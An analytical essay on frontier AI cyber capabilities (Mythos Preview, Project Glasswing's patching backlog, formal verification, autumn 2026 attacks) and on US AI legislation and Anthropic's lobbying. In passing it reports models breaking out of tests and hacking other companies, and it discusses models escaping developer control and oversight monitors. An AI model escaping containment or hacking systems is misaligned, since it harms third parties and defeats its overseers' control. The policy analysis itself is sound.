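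The best independent review is Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which treats finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills. On a combination of about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit building, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (likely range 3 to 13 months). Its advantage in finding flaws was less clear. Twenty-one large organisations recorded about 2.4 times as many serious flaws in April as in a typical month of 2025, and 3.6 times as many in May. But Anthropic had also paid for a lot of searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and reported four other issues that turned out not to be vulnerabilities.

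So the model's most certain improvement was in writing exploits, a skill that attackers need more than defenders do. Defenders benefit too, because a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real and saves them from chasing false alarms.

### How long the defenders had it to themselves

Anthropic withheld the model because no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. It expected other developers to have similar models soon and wanted the most important software repaired before then.

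Anthropic named the effort Project Glasswing, and its launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Choosing a few large software makers was sensible, because one repair by Apple or Microsoft can protect hundreds of millions of people who never use Claude.

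OpenAI released GPT-5.5 the same month. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, it completed the 32-step attack in three of ten attempts, as many as the first version of Mythos Preview. Schneier (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, pointed out that OpenAI's model was generally available. But Glasswing's partners had the later and stronger version of Mythos Preview, which was still four or five months ahead of GPT-5.5 at building exploits, by Epoch AI's measure.

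AISI thinks hacking abilities increasingly arise as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. If so, any developer that builds good coding agents will also build agents that are good at hacking, even if it doesn't want to. In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, called on organisations to act. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took this to mean that the agencies no longer believed anyone could restrict these abilities to benign users. By November the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro had roughly matched Mythos Preview's successor in simulated attacks, so defenders' head start over people who rely on open models lasted about seven months at most.

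This supports the counterbalance claim in one respect. If Anthropic had never built Mythos Preview, OpenAI would probably still have released GPT-5.5 that spring, and attackers would have gained similar abilities at about the same time. The partners would have lost some months of access to a better model and a large budget for using it. But OpenAI also runs a programme for defenders called Daybreak, and might have done more of this work if Anthropic had not.

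### From a found flaw to an installed fix

Finding a software flaw doesn't protect anyone by itself. Someone has to confirm the flaw and report it to the software's maintainers, who have to write a fix, and then everyone who runs the software has to install it.

AI has made the first step, finding flaws, so fast that the others can't keep up. Anthropic said in the May update to its *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla had fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

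Open-source software, which anyone can use and alter, was harder to repair because much of it depends on volunteers. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 such projects, and their maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported to them. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. By contrast, companies that used a weaker Claude model on their own code fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, without having to persuade anyone else to do the work.

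The table shows how the open-source work progressed. Openwall (2026) copied the May figures from Anthropic's public dashboard, and the later figures come from the dashboard's November update (Anthropic, 2026).

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Share fixed | 6% | 12% |
| Reported, with no known fix | 1,499 | 4,458 |

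The proportion of flaws fixed doubled, but the number waiting for a fix tripled. Claude models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws, and outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of them, judging 94% of those to be real.

The backlog may be smaller than it looks. More than 3,000 of the reports went to maintainers without an outside check, so some are probably false alarms. Anthropic can also miss a fix that a maintainer doesn't announce. *Anthropic's About this dashboard* (2026) adds that many reported findings turned out to be duplicates, which the company stopped counting in November.

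Outsiders have found other problems with the figures. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared the dashboard with Anthropic's detailed ledger about five months into the project. The dashboard showed 421 fixes, but the ledger showed only 202. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude called 91.5% serious, while the maintainers called 51.3% serious. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, but still considers AI very valuable for finding them. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called the data "fishy" and objected that Anthropic withheld the details needed to check it.

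Garrity also noticed 18 flaws that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them. Other people were evidently finding some of the same flaws as Anthropic, so attackers could also find them during the months they wait for review.

Nobody has a comparable count for the last step, installation. Anthropic warns that "patched" on its dashboard means only that the maintainer has released a fix. Thousands of organisations may then have to install it, each on its own schedule. A hospital has to check that the new version works with its other systems, and may have to take a service offline. An open-source library is often built into other companies' products, so each company has to add the repaired version and release its own update. Some devices never get an update because the manufacturer has stopped supporting them. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* raises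 the question of how much people can clean up with a head start of a few months, and "what will never get fixed?"

### How a published fix helps attackers

Attackers can also learn about a flaw from its fix. They can compare the old version of a program with the new one, see which lines changed, and work out what was wrong. Anyone who hasn't installed the fix is then easier to attack. The software industry tries to limit this by withholding the technical details of a flaw until about 45 days after a fix comes out, but the changed code in open-source software is public immediately.

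In several of the tests on which Mythos Preview did best, the model receives a description of a known flaw and must build an exploit for it. An attacker who studies a published fix starts from much the same position, so improvement at this task matters a great deal.

Suppose, to use invented figures, that half of the computers still lacking a fix install it every 30 days, and that attackers need 20 days to turn the fix into an exploit. The average computer is then open to attack for about 27 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the average rises to about 42 days, and owners would have to install fixes one and a half times as fast to bring it back to 27. Epoch AI likewise concluded that if models like Mythos became widely available, organisations would need to patch much faster to prevent a large rise in successful attacks.

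Glasswing helped most where one company controls both the patch and its delivery, as Mozilla does with its self-updating browser. It could do much less for a company that takes three months to install a patch Microsoft has already released.

### Proving that code is safe

One way to escape this cycle is to prove that a piece of software has no flaws of a certain kind, so there are none to patch. Engineers call this formal verification. For a long time it took too much work to use on ordinary software. Verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system, took 20 person-years.

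In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that feeds programs huge numbers of unusual inputs and watches for crashes. Such testing can miss the one input that causes trouble, as the FFmpeg flaw shows, but a proof covers every input up to a certain size. Claude's proofs ran to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), and a computer can check them, so nobody has to trust that Claude reasoned correctly. In the process, Claude found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

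Proving that software is free of certain flaws favours defenders more than bug hunting does. Both attackers and defenders can use a list of new flaws, but attackers mostly learn from a proof where not to look.

The guarantees apply only to 239 test programs built from the libraries, with inputs under 64 megabytes, in a simplified model of Linux running on a RISC-V chip. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the guarantees rule out crashes, memory errors and failed internal checks. Most phones and laptops use other chips, and other programs may use the libraries in ways the tests don't cover.

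Some of the worst flaws cause no crash. Mythos Preview found one in wolfSSL, a security library used by billions of devices, that would have let an attacker forge the certificate that shows a bank's website is genuine. The program would have accepted the forgery and kept running normally. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with such errors, which automated tools rarely detect because the software breaks its own unwritten rules without visibly failing. The researchers tried four ways of finding them with language models, and the simplest worked best. This result may help defenders find more of these bugs, but some may remain.

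Organisations still have to install the verified version, and developers need a new proof when they change the code. Formal verification could therefore make new software much safer over several years, but it came too late to have much effect on the attacks that autumn.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

Companies in Japan must report breaches of personal information to a government commission within three to five days of discovery. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) gives the commission's preliminary count of 830 reports of unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month from April to June. That is about 52 a day, at least eight times the spring rate. The commission received 2,094 reports between April and mid-October, already more than the 1,256 in the whole of the previous financial year.

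The number of reports over a given period can differ from the number of attacks, because one break-in at a cloud provider can lead many of its customers to file reports, and a company may discover in October that someone got in during August. AI also may not have caused the whole rise, though *Cyberattacks Are Skyrocketing in Japan as Researchers Trace AI-Assisted Intrusions* (Gooding, 2026) reports that researchers have linked some intrusions to it. AI may also have helped attackers in a way unrelated to finding flaws. News On Japan's *AI Breaks Japan* suggests that the Japanese language used to protect companies from foreign hackers, and that AI has removed this barrier. If so, Japan's increase would be a poor guide to other countries.

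The rise extended beyond Japan. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre saw a marked increase from September. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks...* (2026).

The evidence best fits the view that defences still work but are often used too late. The British agency said the attacks it had seen were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. Many victims seem to have lacked protections that already existed, whereas if AI had made defence hopeless, we would expect more successful attacks on well-protected organisations. Experts quoted in News On Japan's *Cyberattacks Hit Japanese Police and Businesses* similarly blame slow decisions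 by Japanese organisations for letting damage spread.

The rise would probably have been somewhat larger without Glasswing, since computers with the updates no longer have the flaws that Mozilla and others repaired. Nobody has estimated how much larger. Researchers could learn more by checking how many of the autumn's victims were attacked through flaws that already had a fix, and whether organisations that install updates quickly suffered fewer breaches. Many intruders also use stolen passwords or badly configured systems, and finding bugs in Linux would not stop them.

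Anthropic has widened access to its models since the spring, and in October it began offering its strongest ones with fewer restrictions, in three tiers, to security professionals who qualify. More defenders can now use these models, but the organisations in most danger may be those with no security staff to apply for access.

### What carries over to biology

Delays weaken biological defence even more than software defence, because most of the delay with a vaccine comes after scientists have designed it. With a seven-month lead, a developer could repair a lot of software but probably couldn't finish a new vaccine.

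Disclosure is also harder in biology than in software. When Anthropic privately reports a browser flaw to Mozilla, Mozilla can fix it, and the report soon loses most of its value to attackers. If a model found a way to make a virus more dangerous, no one could fix the human immune system in the same way, so the report would remain dangerous for years.

Screening DNA orders is the biological defence that most resembles a software update. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether a customer is asking for part of a dangerous organism or toxin. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers showed that AI could redesign toxins so that this software often missed them. The team told the software's makers privately, and most of them released improved versions. These still missed about 3% of the designs most likely to work, and screening can't stop someone who buys from a company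 that doesn't screen.

Other defences, such as cleaner indoor air and stocks of protective masks, take years to put in place, so a developer that wants them ready when a dangerous model arrives has to pay for them well in advance. In late 2025 OpenAI invested in Valthos, a start-up that makes software to detect biological threats and update treatments, and in Red Queen Bio, which uses AI to prepare countermeasures. Valthos raised $30 million and Red Queen Bio raised $15 million, including money from other investors. The total is less than half the value of the free use Anthropic offered for Glasswing. Anthropic's published work on biological risk has concentrated on testing its models and restricting what they will help with.

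## Whether safety-minded developers bring about binding rules

A careless developer can ignore a published safety method, and an attacker can wait for an open-weight model to catch up with one that has safeguards, but neither can be sure of escaping a law. Supporters of Anthropic have long argued that its greatest effect could be political, because legislators listen to a company at the frontier, which can ask them for rules that bind everyone. Since 2024 Anthropic has taken positions on several bills and agreements, and these can be compared with what it said it wanted.

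### Why a company may want a rule it won't follow alone

A developer may be sincere when it lobbies for a rule that it declines to follow voluntarily, even though this looks hypocritical. In an invented example, three equally advanced developers could each spend three extra months testing every new model. The delay would cost a developer $2 billion in postponed sales, plus $6 billion in lost customers if its rivals didn't wait too. Each company's tests would make everyone safer, a benefit that each developer values at $3 billion. A developer that was the only one to test would pay $8 billion for a benefit of $3 billion, so it refuses. Under a law that covered all three, it would pay $2 billion for a benefit of $9 billion, so it lobbies for the law.

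A developer with no interest in safety might support the same law. If compliance costs every company $20 million a year, it takes 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $20 billion, but half that of a start-up that earns $40 million. The large company gains if the start-up closes, even if the tests prevent no harm. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry shapes regulation to serve itself instead of the public.

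A developer that wants safety and one that wants to shut out competitors would send Congress the same letter supporting regulation, so the details of the rules they ask for are better evidence of their motives. A company trying to shut out competitors has no reason to exempt small firms. If its aim is safety, it should accept duties it doesn't already perform and shouldn't oppose legislators' proposals for rules stricter than its own draft.

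### From a veto to three state laws

| Measure | Anthropic | Other developers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | Asked for changes, then gave cautious support | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it; Musk supported it | The governor vetoed it |
| SB 53, California, 2025 | Endorsed it before the final vote | OpenAI and Meta preferred federal rules | Law |
| RAISE Act, New York, 2025 | Doubted the first version, supported the final one | OpenAI also supported the final version | Law, in a weaker form |
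| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Amodei and several co-founders signed | Senior staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta signed | No law so far |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Signed | OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed | Voluntary |

SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down. Anthropic asked legislators to drop a proposed new regulator and to limit the state's power to sue over poor precautions before they had caused any harm. Legislators made several of these changes, so Anthropic's clearest effect on the bill was to make it milder. In August 2024, a week before the final vote, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but that he wasn't certain. Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that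 it singled out models by size and cost instead of by how people used them.

Amodei explained this caution in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026. In 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules might have imposed pointless work while missing the real risks. He wanted laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures and incidents, so that legislators could write better-aimed rules later. By June 2026 he thought it was time to write those rules. He compared AI models to aircraft, which a regulator can ground if they fail its tests.

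SB 53, a California disclosure law, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. Its main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Anthropic was the first leading developer to endorse it, two years after voluntarily publishing its own framework. This is the best example of a careful developer's practice becoming a legal duty for its rivals. But California might well have passed something similar without Anthropic. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, also wrote SB 53, and he drew on a report by experts whom Governor Newsom had appointed after vetoing the earlier bill.

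SB 53 also lets each company decide how strict its framework should be. It had been in force for less than two months when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026. The law made the company publish and explain the change, but couldn't prevent it. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects California's choices in applying the law to affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

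The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, worried that it was too broad and could hurt smaller companies. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after replacing much of the text with language based on SB 53, dropping the ban and cutting the largest fine to $3 million. Amodei now lists RAISE among the laws Anthropic helped to pass, along with Illinois's SB 315 of 2026. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as dealing with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

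### The employees' statement and the White House accord

The statement *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to build them. With such tools, outsiders could check whether a slowdown was happening and hold every company to the same rules.

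The signatories weren't yet asking any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they didn't want a pause. Axios reported that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. Bitter rivals are likely to agree only on a text that requires little of them, but the statement showed that people at every leading American developer except xAI thought a common rule might become necessary.

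Two months later, on 29 September, President Trump and the heads or senior executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the term Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that it asks of each developer:

- controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including whether it hacks other systems
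- an internal team that checks that these controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator who checks them as well
- an independent committee of the board that receives all the reports and makes sure problems are fixed

The accord creates no legal duties and has no penalties. It also sets no limit on speed, so Gan expects the race to continue as fast as before. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) quotes Amodei telling reporters that the accord was only "a start", whereas David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

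The accord mentions that its measures might eventually become law. In early December a White House body called the SI Force gave frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. This deadline puts some pressure on a company that signed in September and then did nothing, but the current president or a future one could drop it at any time.

### The bill that leaked

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. It would have allowed the government to block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that the risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model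 escaping its developer's control. The wording resembles that of California's SB 53, but SB 53 uses its thresholds to decide what companies must disclose, while Anthropic's draft used them to limit when the government could block a model. If a model might help build a dangerous successor within a year, that risk might not count as imminent, and the government could not block the model because of it.

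In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) compares the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July. The Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court to block a model. The court would have given no special weight to the views of the department or the outside evaluators, and would have had to consider how a ban would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the court would not have had to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

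Evaluators could have certified themselves under Anthropic's draft, and the department could never have set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits. The draft would also have overridden the state laws on frontier AI, including those Anthropic had supported, so only Congress could have strengthened the rules.

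Anthropic replied that the draft represented the policy framework it had been promoting since June. The framework was tougher than the draft, at least on evaluators. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic had proposed a system to rate evaluators and assign them to companies, so that no company could choose the most lenient one. In June, Anthropic also wanted federal law to override state law only where the federal rules were at least as strict, and it called for the override to be "surgical" in its *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

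The draft was better than FRONTIER in some respects. Hashim praises its provisions on companies' security, models that escape containment and automated AI research. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and would change. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reports the promise to revise the draft.

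Hashim thinks the draft came from a company that wanted to protect itself after the executive branch had treated it badly. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and in the summer the government had forced it to suspend two models for several weeks. A company with that experience might reasonably want a judge to decide. But the procedure would also have protected every other developer, including any that Anthropic considers careless.

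### Amodei's outline and the bills before Congress

Six weeks after the leak, Amodei published an outline of federal legislation with five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside each company, a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, and control over the overall pace of frontier development. The speed limit is the waiting period of 60 to 90 days. The government could also block risky training. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei's view that a federal bill should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could go further in most areas. Complying with the federal law would not protect a company from lawsuits.

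By early December, Congress had three serious proposals on frontier AI. Representatives Jacobs and Beyer, both Democrats, and Maloy, a Republican, had drafted the SAFE AI Act. Senator Adam Schiff had introduced the MONITOR Act, and Representative Lori Trahan had revised FRONTIER. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

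| | Amodei's outline | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Outside evaluators, some based inside companies | Government evaluators based inside companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Control over release | Testing and auditing | Models must meet government standards | Government must approve each advanced model | Government can block a model, but sets no binding safety standards |
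| Limit on speed | Wait of 60–90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next | Regulator may limit growth in capabilities or in the resources used | No direct limit | No direct limit |

The SAFE AI Act is stronger than Amodei's outline on several points. The government itself would test models, both before a company used them internally and before release. The regulator could require meaningful human oversight of AI research, which Hashim and colleagues think would let it ban fully automated research. Amodei wants companies to pay for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, while the Act would make them liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people, which appears to be a wider duty.

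MONITOR is the strictest on release because developers would need permission first. Under the other bills, the government would have to find a reason to stop a model. This would write into law what the Trump administration was already doing informally when it held back Anthropic and OpenAI models in the summer. FRONTIER requires the least, although Hashim judged even its July version much stronger than Anthropic's leaked draft.

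Amodei's proposal is more definite about speed than the SAFE AI Act. It would write into law a waiting period for every company, whereas the Act would give a regulator a power to limit growth that it might never use. However, Lifland's group found that the waiting period would have little effect. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the group's model to estimate that it would delay superintelligence by only about four months, because researchers would keep working with the best model already in use.

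The SAFE AI Act's timing is also a serious problem. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the act's measures would start 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028. Clark thinks AI might be fully able to build its own successors before then, in 2027. Until those measures began, the only safeguards would be companies' voluntary measures and any restrictions the administration chose to impose.

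Because none of these measures would bind Chinese developers, Amodei also supports the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills, which aim to restrain China.

### Who gains from the rules

Sacks is the most prominent critic to accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture. In October 2025 he wrote that the company was using fear to win regulation and was mainly responsible for a rush of state laws that was damaging start-ups. Amodei replied that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue, and that Anthropic did not want to harm start-ups, many of which were its customers. In December 2026, the Axios article *AI leaders beg* reported that Sacks had also called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture.

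The evidence for this version of the charge is weak. Besides SB 53's exemption, FRONTIER places lighter duties on smaller developers, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) notes. Anthropic's leaked draft would have done little to keep out competitors, because a start-up could easily have bought a cheap audit from a self-certified evaluator. The charge has more force for a well-funded newcomer that wants to train a frontier model. Such a company would face the full cost of compliance before it had any customers.

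Karpf makes a different complaint, which fits the record better. He believes Amodei means what he writes, but says Anthropic has always asked for regulation that suits Anthropic, such as making other companies adopt the tests it already uses. He thinks an industry that sets its own pace will change the rules when they become inconvenient. Anthropic's February rewrite of its safety policy and the leaked draft both support his view.

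Karpf also doubts that evaluators based inside a company would stay independent. Anthropic advertises junior jobs at about $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn as much, people with a stake in the company will probably be paying them, and if they earn a fifth of that, they will end up applying to work there. He compares the arrangement to Enron's with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose Enron's fraud. Government supervisors do work alongside bank staff, but only because the law requires it.

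Amodei's November outline partly addresses this, since he now wants the law to require such evaluators everywhere, but it doesn't specify who would pay them. Under the SAFE AI Act, evaluators would still be tempted to leave for the companies, because the government would struggle to match the salaries there.

Sacks and Karpf both distrust Anthropic's influence on the rules. But Sacks welcomed an accord that lets companies police themselves, while Karpf wants regulators to be tougher and hold companies liable for the harm their products cause.

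### What moved legislators

In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a plan by Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte to stop states from making their own AI rules for three years. By December, no serious proposal would override stronger state laws. Anthropic didn't lead this change. Its leaked October draft would still have overridden state laws, and the SAFE AI Act's sponsors called their proposal a floor for state laws eleven days before Amodei's November essay.

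The sponsors gave other reasons for acting. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs complains that companies write their own rules while their models break out of tests and hack other companies. Beyer mentions both the incidents and the growing number of expert warnings. OpenAI's accident may have done more to bring about regulation than any request from Anthropic, and it would probably have happened even if Anthropic had never existed.

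Anthropic's influence is easier to see in the proposal to base evaluators inside companies. Amodei made it in September and committed his company to it. That same weekend, Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions and wanted a law to require them everywhere. Two months later, the SAFE AI Act's sponsors adopted a stricter version that used government staff. This is roughly how a careful developer is supposed to bring about a common rule, although others had proposed similar oversight before.

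The leaked draft could have had the opposite effect, by letting legislators treat a weak bill as the most that even a safety-minded company thought necessary. Hashim feared that it would prevent stronger regulation. So far it hasn't, since all three December proposals go further.

AI companies and their leaders are also spending money on elections. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state rules, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave his own money. Its first target was Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. This spending shows that both sides expect legislation to matter, but not whether it has changed any votes.

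None of the three federal proposals is law. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had passed House committees, but none had reached a vote of the full House (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, thinks the Democrats could push a bill through after they take control of both chambers in January, though the White House may be unenthusiastic about it. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, and therefore many Republican votes. Anthropic may struggle to win those votes because Amodei is, according to Basu, a "MAGA bogeyman", a hate figure for Trump's supporters.
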